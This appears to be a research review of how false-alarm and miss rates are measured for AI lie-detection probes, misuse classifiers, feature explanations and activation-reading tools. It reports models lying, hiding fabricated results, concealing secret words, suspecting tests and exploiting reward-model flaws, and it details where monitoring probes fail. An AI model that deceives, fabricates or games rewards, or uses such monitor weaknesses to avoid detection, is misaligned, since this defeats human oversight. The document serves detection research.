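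Some of the lies the probe missed may have debatable labels, so not every miss is necessarily a probe error. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues found that many of the missed lies were subtle, and that several revealed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful answer did. In one case, both answers disclosed that explosives hidden in religious artefacts had passed the system's checks, and the probe gave both a probability of 0.09.

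*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) suggests that the training data also affect how well a probe detects deception. Probes trained on spontaneous deception detected it better than probes trained on instructed deception did. They worked on response tokens but found little signal at the last prompt token, before the model began to answer.

Moving a probe to a new dataset can also raise the FPR sharply. During training, *Scaling Trends* sends the answers its probe flags to an expensive, careful evaluator and the rest to a cheaper one that tends to prefer convincing lies. A missed lie can therefore teach the model to lie, while a false alarm only adds an expensive check, so the researchers fixed the TPR and let the FPR vary. In one test on familiar data, the probe had an AUC of 0.996 and flagged 10.3% of the honest answers when set to catch every lie. When they trained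 the probe for the 8-billion-parameter model on a different dataset and aimed for a TPR of 99%, it flagged roughly half of the honest answers, which would remove much of the saving from using the cheaper evaluator.

### Detecting the instruction instead of the lie

A probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions may learn to recognize the instruction rather than the lie, and models do not always obey their instructions. Jayabahu measured how often instruction and behavior differ in a game where a model knows a secret bit and must report it to an ally or a rival. On trials where the deceptive instruction called for a lie, Llama-3.1-8B lied 68.8% of the time under that instruction and 11.8% of the time under the honest one. The table applies these rates to 500 trials under each instruction.

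| | Lies | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|
| Honest instruction | 59 | 441 |
| Deceptive instruction | 344 | 156 |

Suppose that a probe recognizes the instruction perfectly and ignores the answer. Judged by its training labels, it has a TPR of 100% and an FPR of 0%. As a lie detector, it catches 344 of the 403 lies, or 85%, and flags 156 of the 597 honest answers, or 26%. The share of trials on which the two labels agree is

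½ × [(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive],

where d is the rate of lying under each instruction. Here it is 78.5%. Researchers can calculate it before they train a probe. If it is 100%, because the model always obeys, no test on that data can tell an instruction detector from a lie detector.

Jayabahu inserted ready-made responses that stated no value, so none contained a lie. Probes still separated responses under the honest instruction from those under the deceptive one. The AUC was at least 0.989 when the test examples came from the same episodes as the training examples, and 0.66 to 0.95 when both the episodes and the wordings were new. Any alarm on these responses would be false. When the episodes were familiar, the AUC reached 1.000, so a threshold that flagged no responses under the honest instruction could flag practically all of those under the deceptive one.

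Checks on harmless text may not reveal such a fault. Jayabahu also fitted probes for the secret bit using only trials with allies, where the true answer and the answer the model should give are the same. Under one wording of the prompt, two of these probes were 100% accurate on new ally trials, but on trials with rivals one had an AUC of 0.986 and the other 0.080, meaning that the second ranked nearly every pair backwards. Adding rival trials to the training data solved the problem in most of the main tests, but that fix requires labelled examples of deception. The main experiments cover a single game with one-token answers, so they show that this fault can occur but not how often.

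*The Geometry of Lies* lists things that probes have detected instead of lying, including negation, writing style, how probable the text is, and scenarios that merely involve deception. A probe that detects such scenarios could flag an honest answer to a question about fraud.

If truthful and dishonest answers are paired with the same prompt, the system prompt gives no clue to the label, as *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) points out. The probes trained on ready-made answers in *Scaling Trends* used data of this kind but were still close to chance on spontaneous lies, so removing this cue is not enough to make a probe detect them.

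### How Google weighs false alarms for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues faced the same choice of negatives for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They divided harmless prompts into ordinary traffic and "hard negatives", legitimate security questions that resemble such requests, such as one asking how the 2017 Equifax breach worked.

Kramár and colleagues choose the threshold that minimizes a weighted average of error rates, with weights of 50 for the FPR on ordinary traffic, 5 for the share of attacks missed, and 2 for the FPR on hard negatives. One extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic therefore counts as much as 10 points of missed attacks or 25 points of false alarms on hard negatives. They want the probe almost never to flag ordinary users, but accept that it will sometimes flag a security researcher.

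The list of datasets shows no hard negatives in the validation data used to set the threshold, so the weight of 2 affects only the final test score. The test data also differ from the validation data by design. For example, none of the ordinary validation prompts are about coding, while all of the short ordinary test prompts are. Some sets of test prompts average more than 900,000 tokens, although most of the probes were trained only on short prompts.

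The table compares three kinds of probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier. The selected probe, which Kramár and colleagues chose for further experiments, averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. The attention probe uses a weighted average over all tokens, with weights it learns in training.

| Error rate | Selected probe | Attention probe | Attention probe with maximum pooling | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
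|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR, ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.9% | 0.3% |
| FPR, ordinary long prompts | 1.2% | 0.0% | 44.0% | 0.7% |
| FPR, hard negatives, one turn | 6.7% | 10.1% | 17.4% | 14.1% |
| FPR, hard negatives, several turns | 11.5% | 3.3% | 70.5% | 19.7% |
| Attacks missed, short prompts | 8.6% | 10.0% | 8.3% | 8.6% |
| Attacks missed, long prompts | 3.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 6.1% |

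The selected probe's FPR is about ten times higher on one-turn hard negatives than on ordinary short prompts, and 16 times higher on hard negatives with several turns. Gemini 2.5 Flash does worse on both, so the prompts themselves are part of the difficulty. The exact rates are uncertain. All the percentages for hard negatives with several turns are multiples of 1/61, which suggests that the 11.5% rate represents seven false alarms in 61 conversations. The 95% interval would then run from about 5% to 22%. By contrast, the test set for ordinary short prompts has 33,132 examples.

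The two attention columns show the effect of pooling on long prompts. With the weighted average, the probe flags no harmless prompts but misses 88% of the attacks, because a short malicious request has little influence on an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens. With the maximum, it misses none of the attacks but flags 44% of the harmless prompts. The selected probe avoids most of both errors by using short windows, but it misses 42% of the attacks that a language model had disguised as part of a story.

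Even an FPR of 0.7% is high for a service whose users are mostly innocent. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack and the probe caught 91% of them, only about 1% of its alarms would be real. Kramár and colleagues therefore also tested a combination with two thresholds. The system accepts prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini gave a lower weighted error than either classifier alone, though the error bars are wide. They also report that such a combination can have a lower error than Gemini 2.5 Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost.

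## How are false alarms measured for explanations of neurons and features?

An activation probe starts with a concept and looks for it in a model's activations. Other interpretability research starts with one unit inside the model and uses a language model, called the explainer, to describe the texts that activate it, for example as "days of the week". The description should predict which new texts will activate the unit, so it works as a detector. A false positive is a text that fits the description but doesn't activate the unit.

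The unit being explained can be a neuron, but a single neuron often fires on several unrelated kinds of text. To separate these, researchers train a small network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Its encoder turns the model's activations at a token into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activations from that list. Each position in the list is a feature, which fires on a token when its number is above zero. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) used SAEs with up to 262,000 features, of which a few dozen fire on a typical token.

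*SAEExplainer* (2026) gives an example of a false positive from Neuronpedia, a public website of SAE features. One feature was described as being about web development instructions, but texts written to match that description did not activate it at all. The feature responded to a narrower topic, the programming language Dart.

### Why the strongest examples are not enough

Perhaps the most common check is to show people the texts or images that activate a unit most strongly and ask whether the description fits them. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, point out that this measures only recall, because every example activates the unit. They imagine a neuron that fires on pictures of pets, and test it on two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The description "pet" fits exactly the three pictures that activate the neuron. "Animal" also fits those three,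 so it has perfect recall too, but half the pictures it fits do not activate the neuron.

Adding random texts as negatives exposes only the broadest descriptions, because features fire rarely. Paulo and colleagues report that most features are active in less than 0.1% of the text. Suppose a feature fires on 0.1% of passages, and its description fits all of these and another 0.4%. The false-positive rate is only 0.4% and the balanced accuracy is 99.8%, but four out of five passages that fit the description do not activate the feature.

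A test with 100 random negatives, the number Paulo and colleagues use, would produce no false positives for this description 67% of the time. By the rule of three, finding no false positives in 100 negatives supports only the claim that the FPR is below about 3%. At a base rate of 0.1%, an FPR of 3% means a precision of about 3%, even if the description fits every passage that activates the feature.

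### Four scoring procedures

In all four procedures, the scorer is usually a language model, and the usual summary is a single number that does not show false positives separately.

| Procedure | The scorer's task | Negatives | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict how strongly the unit fires at each token | Inactive tokens, in strongly activating and random texts | Correlation |
| Detection | Decide whether each passage activates the unit | Random inactive passages | Accuracy or AUC |
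| Fuzzing | Decide whether the marked tokens in a passage fit the description | Random inactive passages with arbitrary tokens marked | Accuracy or AUC |
| Intruder test | Find the one passage in five that does not activate the unit | A passage that activates other features | Accuracy (20% is chance) |

In 2023, researchers at OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL and introduced **simulation** to score the descriptions. GPT-4 read each description and predicted the neuron's activation at every token of ten texts, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

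*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) shows how this test can miss a false positive. In its hypothetical example, a neuron fires only on "2000" but is described as firing on "year 2000 and 2001". If one text in 1,000 contains "2001", there is a 0.5% chance that at least one of the five random texts does. In the other 99.5% of tests, the description can get a perfect score even though the neuron does not fire on one of the two years it covers.

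For **detection**, Paulo and colleagues show the scorer five passages at a time. They use 100 activating passages per feature, ten from each tenth of the range of activation strengths, and 100 random inactive ones. The median score in their main tests was about 0.75, compared with 0.51 for descriptions assigned at random. A score of 0.75 could mean that the description fits 75% of the activating passages and 25% of the others, or half of the activating passages and none of the others. If the feature activates on 0.1% of passages, the precision would be 0.3% in the first case and 100% in the second.

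In one experiment, Paulo and colleagues plot accuracy on inactive passages separately. Descriptions written only from the strongest examples were better at rejecting inactive passages but missed more passages with weaker activations. For one feature, the description written from the strongest examples was about buffers that separate or protect things, and had a detection accuracy of 0.74. The description written from examples across the whole range of activations also covered "buff" and the television character Buffy, and had an accuracy of 0.93.

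**Fuzzing** tests individual tokens, but its negatives can be very easy. One feature, described as "URLs or hyperlinks containing query parameters", scored 0.97 on fuzzing and only 0.19 on simulation. In fuzzing, the scorer only had to distinguish marked links from marked words that were mostly not links. In simulation, it also had to work out which part of each link activates the feature.

### Passing the test without the description

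Easy negatives can also differ from the positives in ways that have nothing to do with the feature. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined stored fuzzing tests from Neuronpedia for 500 features of GPT-2 small. Each test has 20 activating passages, cropped to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, so the middle token is almost always marked. It also has five inactive passages, where a program picks the tokens to mark.

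Chen tried a rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked and ignores both the description and the words. It had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that scored the tests. A rule that only counts the marks reached 0.969, because inactive passages average 3.6 marks and activating ones average 1.9.

The site does not store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the scoring program's code. If the program had placed the negatives' marks at uniformly random positions, the middle-token rule would have scored 0.880. The counting rule does not depend on where the marks are.

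These rules correspond to the blind baselines in membership inference. Their success shows that a scorer could pass the test without using the description, though the language models may have used it. For the first 50 features, Chen found 16 cases per scorer where the middle-token rule gave the wrong answer, and the language models rarely made the same mistake. Chen also found no evidence that the flaw changes which features rank highest, but tested this with only one scorer and 49 features.

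The simulation data have a similar weakness. OpenAI's files list the five strongest texts first, and a rule that predicts activation throughout those five had an average correlation of 0.227 over 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions. GPT-4 did not see the order, but a scorer could achieve much of the same correlation by distinguishing strongly activating texts from random ones, without identifying which tokens matter.

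Chen recommends reporting the best rule of this kind beside every score. For fuzzing, giving each inactive passage the marks of a randomly chosen activating one would make the marks uninformative. Chen derives this remedy but has not tested it. It would not fix the small number of negatives. With five per test, the FPR for one feature can only be a multiple of 20%.

### Intruder tests

*Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) tests features without using descriptions. The evaluator sees five passages, each 32 tokens long with some tokens marked. Four activate the feature, and the evaluator has to find the intruder that does not. If people can do this reliably, the feature has a recognizable pattern, even if nobody can put it into words.

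Paulo and Belrose served as the human evaluators and found the intruder 64% of the time across 105 features, and 78% when the activating passages came from the strongest tenth. Claude Sonnet 3.5's accuracy on the same features correlated with theirs at 0.83.

With each wrong answer, the evaluator both accepts the intruder and rejects a passage that activates the feature. At 64% accuracy, the evaluators accepted 36% of the intruders and rejected 9% of the activating passages. But they knew each set contained exactly one intruder, so 36% is not the rate at which they would accept inactive passages seen one at a time.

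The intruders are also closer to random text than to near misses. An intruder has to activate some other feature, but 32 features fire on every token in the SAEs that Paulo and Belrose trained, so practically any passage qualifies.

### Negatives that nearly fit

Random passages rarely contain the words that activate a feature, so, as Paulo and colleagues acknowledge, they can't show whether the feature fires on a word everywhere or only in certain contexts. They suggest taking negative examples from passages that activate a similar feature. Two features are similar if the decoder gives them nearly the same direction in the model's activations.

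For each feature, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) takes up to 50 activating passages, 50 random inactive passages and up to 50 harder negatives, which are inactive passages in which a similar feature fires. It reports separate AUCs for the random and the harder negatives. Comparing them shows how much of a good score depends on easy negatives, but not how many near misses the description would wrongly include.

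This practice is not yet standard. *DECODE* (2026), which appeared in the same month, uses randomly sampled inactive passages. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* proposes a reporting checklist that covers the text collection, the choice of activating examples, the number of random draws, the explainer model and the stability of the scores. The checklist has no entry for negatives or false positives.

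Its experiments do show that scores for individual features should be interpreted with caution. When the researchers repeated the detection test with different random draws of activating examples, consistent differences between features accounted for only 7% of the variation in scores on one model and 18% on the other.

### How often does matching text fail to activate the unit?

Testers can measure precision directly by collecting texts that fit a description and checking whether the unit fires. Huang and colleagues did this for 300 GPT-2 XL neurons with the best simulation scores, 0.8 or higher. For each description, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit and put each one in a sentence. The neurons fired on 64% of the sentences, so 36% were false positives. One neuron, described as "days of the week", fired in a sentence about Wednesday but not in one about Thursday.

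Recall was measured by searching a large text collection for phrases that activated each neuron and having GPT-3.5 judge whether the neuron's description fit them. The descriptions fit 50% of the phrases. Among these neurons, a higher simulation score did not go with a better F1 score (the correlation was −0.1). These figures come from an early method applied to single neurons, and the precision also depends on which examples GPT-3.5 happened to list.

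Low precision can occur because the description is too broad or because the feature fires on only some of the texts that share a pattern. In "feature absorption", for example, a feature for mathematics stays inactive on algebra because a more specific algebra feature fires instead. A better-worded description of mathematics would not raise the precision.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, isolate the second cause by leaving out the description:

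1. They collect 15 short texts that activate a feature.
2. They give these to GPT-4.1-mini, which writes ten similar texts.
3. They run the new texts through the model and record the share on which the feature fires.

They call this share the feature's sensitivity because they treat the feature as a detector for the pattern. If we instead treat the description as the detector, the same number is the precision of an ideal description, one that fits the look-alike texts and nothing broader.

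Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 features, and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million, so features in the larger SAEs failed to fire on about one look-alike text in seven. In one of the larger SAEs, 1,347 of the tested features scored at least 0.9 for interpretability in an automated test. Of these, 82 fired on half of the look-alike texts or fewer, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. The figures for individual features are rough because each was tested on only ten texts. For a feature that fires on five of the ten, the 95% interval for sensitivity runs from about 19% to 81%.

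The result depends on whether the generated texts match the originals, so Tian and colleagues had people judge the match without knowing where each text came from. The positive controls were real activating texts, and the negative controls were texts written for unrelated features. The judges called 79% of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate a feature "indistinguishable" from its examples, close to the 83% for real activating texts. They rated all 16 negative controls as unrelated or weakly related.

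The study covers only features that fire fairly often and still fire when the surrounding text is cut short. These criteria excluded 51% of the features in the smaller SAEs and 79% in the million-feature SAEs, so the averages may not hold for rare features or ones that depend on a long context.

### Which summaries penalize a broad description?

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 ways of scoring descriptions on neurons and other units from image and language models. In one test, they doubled the correct set of examples that fit the description by adding random ones. With a good scoring method, the score should fall, because the description now covers twice as many examples as it should.

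The middle column below gives the calculated result for a feature that fires on 0.1% of texts. It assumes the original description is perfect and scores 1 on every measure. The last column gives the share of real units whose score fell noticeably.

| Summary | Score after doubling the description | Units whose score fell |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.9995 | 54% |
| Correlation, strongest and random texts | Usually 1 | 60% |
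| Correlation, all texts | 0.71 | 99.9% |
| F1 score | 0.67 | 99.8% |
| Precision | 0.50 | 99.8% |

Precision falls sharply when an explanation includes incorrect examples, but not when it misses half of the correct ones. For example, "cat" has perfect precision as an explanation of a neuron that responds to both cats and dogs, although it misses the dogs. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore recommend measures that fall in both cases, such as the F1 score or the correlation over a representative sample.

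Unlike testers of membership inference, researchers evaluating feature explanations can measure the base rate by counting how often a feature fires in a large collection of text, and then report precision at that rate.

### Directions and random directions

Some interpretability measurements have no texts to label as negatives. For example, a researcher might ask whether the direction in a model's activations that separates refused requests from accepted ones is related to morality. One method measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much of this refusal direction lies in the subspace spanned by several directions for moral concepts, which contains every combination of them.

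To interpret the result, researchers usually measure many random directions to see what values arise by chance. These values form the null distribution, and a threshold at its 95th percentile gives an FPR of 5%. A positive control, a direction known to belong in the subspace, then shows whether the test can detect anything at that threshold.

In *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) ran this check on OLMo-3-7B-Instruct at the last token before the model's answer. The positive controls were moral directions, each held out and measured against the moral subspace. They scored between 0.40 and 0.47, below the 95th percentile for random directions (0.557), so the test would have missed every control. A low score for the refusal direction therefore could not show that refusal is unrelated to morality.

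The reason is that the activations at this token vary in very few directions. A random direction in a space of d dimensions typically has a projection of about √(r/d) onto a subspace of r dimensions. For three moral directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, that is 0.03. Reblitz-Richardson estimates the effective number of dimensions with the participation ratio,

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²,

where each λᵢ is the variance of the activations along one of their principal directions. If the variance were spread evenly over 15 directions, PR would be 15. At this token it was 14.7, and √(3/14.7) is 0.45, in the middle of the range for the controls.

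The choice of random directions therefore matters as much as the choice of negative texts. Reblitz-Richardson drew them with the same covariance as the activations, so they mostly pointed along the few directions in which the activations vary. Compared with random directions drawn from all 4,096 dimensions, a score of 0.45 would have looked like overwhelming evidence, even for a direction unrelated to morality.

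Matching the covariance can also make a test useless. In Qwen2.5-7B, one dimension held 59% of the variance, so nearly all the random directions pointed along it. The 95th percentile of the cosine between two random directions was 0.995, where 1 means the directions are identical. Two directions for ethics and morality had a cosine of 0.90, which is below that percentile. The 95th percentile was 0.90 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.26 on OLMo.

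Rescaling every dimension to the same variance reduces the problem but can also remove real structure. In one test, refusal scored 0.20 and the controls 0.10 after rescaling. When Reblitz-Richardson removed the dominant dimensions instead, refusal scored 0.21 and the controls scored between 0.45 and 0.55, which reverses the conclusion.

A value inside the null distribution also needs careful interpretation. At the token where the projection test failed, the directions for refusing and for moral judgement had a cosine of 0.10 on OLMo, while the 95th percentile for random pairs was 0.41. Reblitz-Richardson interprets this as active separation. But if the cosines of random pairs are roughly normally distributed, more than a third of them would be at least as close to zero, so 0.10 is also consistent with unrelated directions.

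Random directions are equally useful as controls when researchers intervene on a model. An earlier test found that pushing Llama-3.1-8B's activations along a "harmfulness" direction reversed 23% of its choices between answering and refusing. Reblitz-Richardson later compared this direction with 20 random ones at two strengths. The harmfulness direction reversed no replies, while the 95th percentile of reversal rates for random directions was 61% at the lower strength and 83% at the higher one. With 20 directions, that percentile depends on the one or two highest values, but the random directions clearly had a large effect.

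All of this evidence comes from one research program and four models, and Reblitz-Richardson observed each kind of failure on only one or two of them. The participation ratio can also raise a false alarm. It flagged a token in GPT-OSS-20B as unsuitable, although the positive controls scored 0.53 there, against a random level of 0.48. Reblitz-Richardson therefore treats the comparison between the controls and the random directions as the deciding check. The paper describes only failures that someone caught, so it gives no estimate of how many others produced a plausible number and went unnoticed.

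## What is a false alarm when a tool describes activations in words?

A tester can check the description of a single feature because it contains one claim, such as "fires on days of the week". Newer tools describe a whole activation in words, without anyone choosing the topic beforehand. One description of an activation from a coding transcript might mention Python, an impatient user and a suspicion that the task is a test. To measure a false-positive rate, the tester has to pick one of these claims and find cases where it is false.

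### How the tools produce words

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of language models that turn an activation into text and back again. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one in three steps:

1. They make two copies of the model they want to study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of one token of its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second copy, the reconstructor, reads only those paragraphs and predicts the activation.
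2. They train both copies on summaries of short texts that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote, because an untrained verbalizer produces nonsense.
3. They use reinforcement learning to reward the verbalizer when the reconstructor's prediction is close to the original activation, and keep training the reconstructor at the same time.

The predictions typically account for 30–40% of the variance in the activations after the second step and 60–80% after the third. The training does not check whether statements in the text are true. For a passage about Korean historical records, one reading referred to a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about a passage's general theme were right more often than specific details, and that statements repeated at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. They could check statements about the passage,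 but not statements about what the model was thinking.

An activation oracle is a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about another model's activations, such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?" *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) describes the standard training data, which combines questions and answers about a model's instructions, yes-or-no classification tasks, and exercises in predicting the tokens just before or after an activation.

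The Jacobian lens gives a ranked list of single tokens instead of prose. Anthropic introduced it in a paper about a "global workspace" in language models and asked an outside researcher for a public review. According to that review, *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, the method first measures how a tiny change in an activation would change the model's output at that token and later ones. Averaging this over many prompts gives a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian. Multiplying an activation by the matrix and applying the model's usual output step gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", "basketball" should score highly at the word "Jordan", because the model has already recalled the fact and may soon use it.

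### Why there is no fixed set of negatives

For a free description, a negative would be a false claim that the tool could have made but did not, and the number of such claims is unlimited. Testers can still measure precision, the share of claims in a reading that are true. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) do this in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* by having Claude Opus 4.8 split each reading into separate claims and grade the ones about the text.

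A tool can raise its precision by making its readings vaguer. When Bazzani and Mossing penalized false claims throughout training, the number of false claims fell, mainly because the readings became vaguer. For an announcement by a university's Korean-language programme, the ordinary NLA wrongly named two other universities, while the penalized one produced "likely university setting". When Bazzani and Mossing instead applied the penalty only in a final 50 rounds of training, the claims became more accurate with little loss of detail.

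*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) measures how vague a description is by its informativeness, −log μ, where μ is the share of all activations that the description is true of. "The model is processing text" is true of every activation, so μ is 1 and the informativeness is zero.

To calculate a false-positive rate, a tester has to choose one claim, a rule for deciding when a reading contains it, and a set of cases where the claim is false. Researchers have done this in four ways.

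| Control | What the tester compares with | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model or ordinary traffic | Cases where the behaviour should be absent | False alarms on cases that resemble the behaviour |
| Wrong target | Cases where a different answer is correct | False alarms when there is nothing to find |
| Sham intervention | Runs in which the researchers change nothing | Side effects of the intervention itself |
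| Text-only reader | The same cases, judged without activations | Errors that both readers share |

### Ordinary conversations as a control for test awareness

Anthropic uses NLAs to look for unspoken test awareness, meaning a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues pick 50 random tokens from the model's responses in a transcript, get an NLA reading for each, and have a language model judge whether the reading refers to a test. One reading that refers to a test is enough to flag the transcript. Two of the researchers graded 186 readings by hand and agreed with the language model on 97% of them.

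Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the public announcement of the method, gives the best-known results. The method flagged 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding tasks, but less than 1% of ordinary Claude.ai conversations. In a further control described in the paper, it flagged 2 of 50 internal transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat this 4% as an approximate noise floor. The method flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those the model never voiced any suspicion.

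The figure for ordinary conversations does limit the false-positive rate, even though nobody knows what the model believed in each one. Suppose it really suspected a test in a share a of them. The share flagged is then

a × TPR + (1 − a) × FPR,

so the FPR cannot exceed the share flagged divided by 1 − a. Unless the model often suspects ordinary users of testing it, the FPR on such conversations is below about 1%.

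But most ordinary conversations don't resemble a coding benchmark. The hard negatives would be benchmark problems that the model takes for real work, and nobody can label those because the model's belief can't be observed. The Claude Code transcripts are closer to SWE-bench, but there are only 50 of them. Two were flagged, which gives a 95% interval of 0.5% to 13.7%. The 26% rate on SWE-bench is clearly above that range, but a 6% rate on another evaluation would fall within it.

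The 26% may also partly reflect recognition of the benchmark's format. The grader counted the reading "Consistent with swebench task format" as test awareness. The verbalizer is a copy of Claude, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that it could in principle infer things that the activation does not contain. It might name the benchmark from an activation that encodes only a bug report in a Python project, laid out in a certain way. A reader could also tell SWE-bench problems from ordinary chats by the text alone, so the gap between 26% and 1% is not in itself evidence about whether the model suspected a test.

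Changing the prompts while keeping the tasks the same gives a fairer comparison. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic, for example by turning a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone in a laboratory. The share flagged was equal or lower in all eleven, though several differences were within the noise. The share also rose when they pushed the model's activations towards a direction for being tested, and fell when they pushed them away from it. These results suggest that the readings track something related to test awareness, but they do not give an error rate. The researchers advise using the figures only to compare evaluations or conditions, since a figure of 20% does not mean that the model suspects a test 20% of the time.

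Taking more readings per transcript produces more false alarms, just as having more turns in a conversation does. If readings were independent, sampling 200 tokens instead of 50 would raise the false-alarm rate on ordinary conversations from 1% to 3.9%. But sampling too few tokens can miss the model's awareness that it is being tested. On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the NLA measure was lower than the share of transcripts in which the model openly mentioned a test, apparently because the 50 sampled tokens rarely fell near the remark.

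### Clean transcripts and clean models

Bazzani and Mossing report a false-positive rate in a test for fabrication. They gave Qwen3-8B 62 office tasks that it could not complete, such as looking up an identifier with a broken tool, and kept the cases in which it reliably made up a result and hid that it had done so. They took 48 NLA readings of each made-up value, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored each reading from 0 to 10 on how clearly it indicated a fabrication. A score of at least 7 counted as a detection. On transcripts without a fabrication, about 1% of readings reached this score.

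An auditor who takes 48 readings of one honest transcript would still have a 38% chance of at least one false alarm, if the readings were independent. Bazzani and Mossing count the share of readings that indicate a fabrication, which a single stray reading hardly changes. Their results varied widely between training runs, so they did not use this test to compare NLAs.

Anthropic's auditing game has no clean cases. Researchers trained the target, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, to exploit known flaws in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. As a result, it has dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes. An AI agent investigates the model and wins if its report identifies the hidden motivation behind these habits. According to Anthropic, agents with an NLA won 12–15% of the time without access to the model's training data, while agents without one won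 less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

Every run investigates a model with a hidden motivation, so the win rate is a true-positive rate. The results don't show how often the agent would report a hidden motivation in an unmodified model. A losing report may still name a root cause. If all the reports named one, then at least 85% of those from agents with an NLA named one that the grading rules rejected. Running the same agent on an ordinary Claude Haiku 3.5 would measure the false-positive rate. Hollinsworth and colleagues made this kind of comparison for their lie-detection probe.

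### Naming the wrong secret

In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested whether a natural language autoencoder (NLA) can identify what fine-tuning has added to a model. They used 20 "Taboo" models, each fine-tuned to conceal a different secret word. For each, they ran the same prompt through the fine-tuned model and the original, subtracted one model's activations from the other's, and gave the difference to the verbalizer. They counted a reading as a hit if it contained the secret word.

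The control was to count how often each model's readings contained the other models' secret words. For Qwen2.5-7B, "book" appeared in 40% of the readings of models with a different secret. Much of the NLA's apparent strength at finding "book" came from mentioning the word whatever the secret was. A tester who checked only for each model's own secret word would have missed this.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues then trained the NLA further on activation differences from six of the models, with a bonus for naming the secret word. They used seven other models to choose the settings and kept the last seven for the final test.

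| Qwen2.5-7B | Before extra training | After extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct word named, seven validation models | 13.7% | 38.4% |
| Correct word named, seven test models | 9.2% | 35.8% |

After training, most wrong words appeared in under 2% of readings. The main exception was "snow", which appeared in up to 12.6% of the readings of other test models. These low rates suggest that the NLA learned to read the differences instead of just mentioning more nouns. But each rate covers only one wrong word. Six wrong words at 2% each could appear in as many as 12% of readings. At that rate, an auditor who accepted any of the seven test words would see about one wrong word for every three correct ones. The ratio would be worse for models whose readings often mention "snow" by mistake.

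What counts as a hit also matters. In one training variant with a smaller bonus, almost every reading contained vocabulary about hints and secrets, whichever activation the verbalizer received. All 20 models conceal something, so a test for that vocabulary would have recorded nearly 100% success. Comparing against a fine-tuned model that conceals nothing would have exposed the problem, but comparing against the other Taboo models would not, since a reading about concealment is true of all of them. The unmodified original model cannot serve as this control, because subtracting its activations from themselves leaves only zeros.

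Near misses are harder to rule out than unrelated answers. Denamganaï tested this with an NLA's own reconstructor, which predicts an activation from a description, and measured how close each prediction was to the real activation. Compared with descriptions of activations from other conversations, the right description gave the closer prediction in all 320 comparisons. Compared with a copy of itself in which one claim had been made false, it gave the closer prediction only 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 percentage points. The 95% interval is about 47% to 73%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing.

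A person would have a harder task than this judge because a person never sees the real activation. The test covers only one NLA and 35 cases, and it assumes that the original readings are true. The changed claims were about the conversation, so a person could check them against the transcript. Still, a tool can look almost free of errors when the wrong answers are unrelated to the right one, yet do little better than chance when they differ from it in one detail. Testing feature descriptions against random passages makes them look better in much the same way.

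### Sham injections

Some researchers ask a model to report on its own activations. In a concept-injection test, they add a direction representing a concept to the activations while the model processes a prompt, then ask whether it notices anything unusual. They know the correct answer because they made the change themselves. The negatives are sham trials, in which they ask the same question without changing anything.

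*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) traces the test to Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, who found in 2025 that a large model could sometimes report that something was unusual and occasionally name the injected concept. Production models gave no false positives in 100 sham trials, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. A model that always answered "no" would also have no false positives, so the sham trials count as evidence only together with the successful detections.

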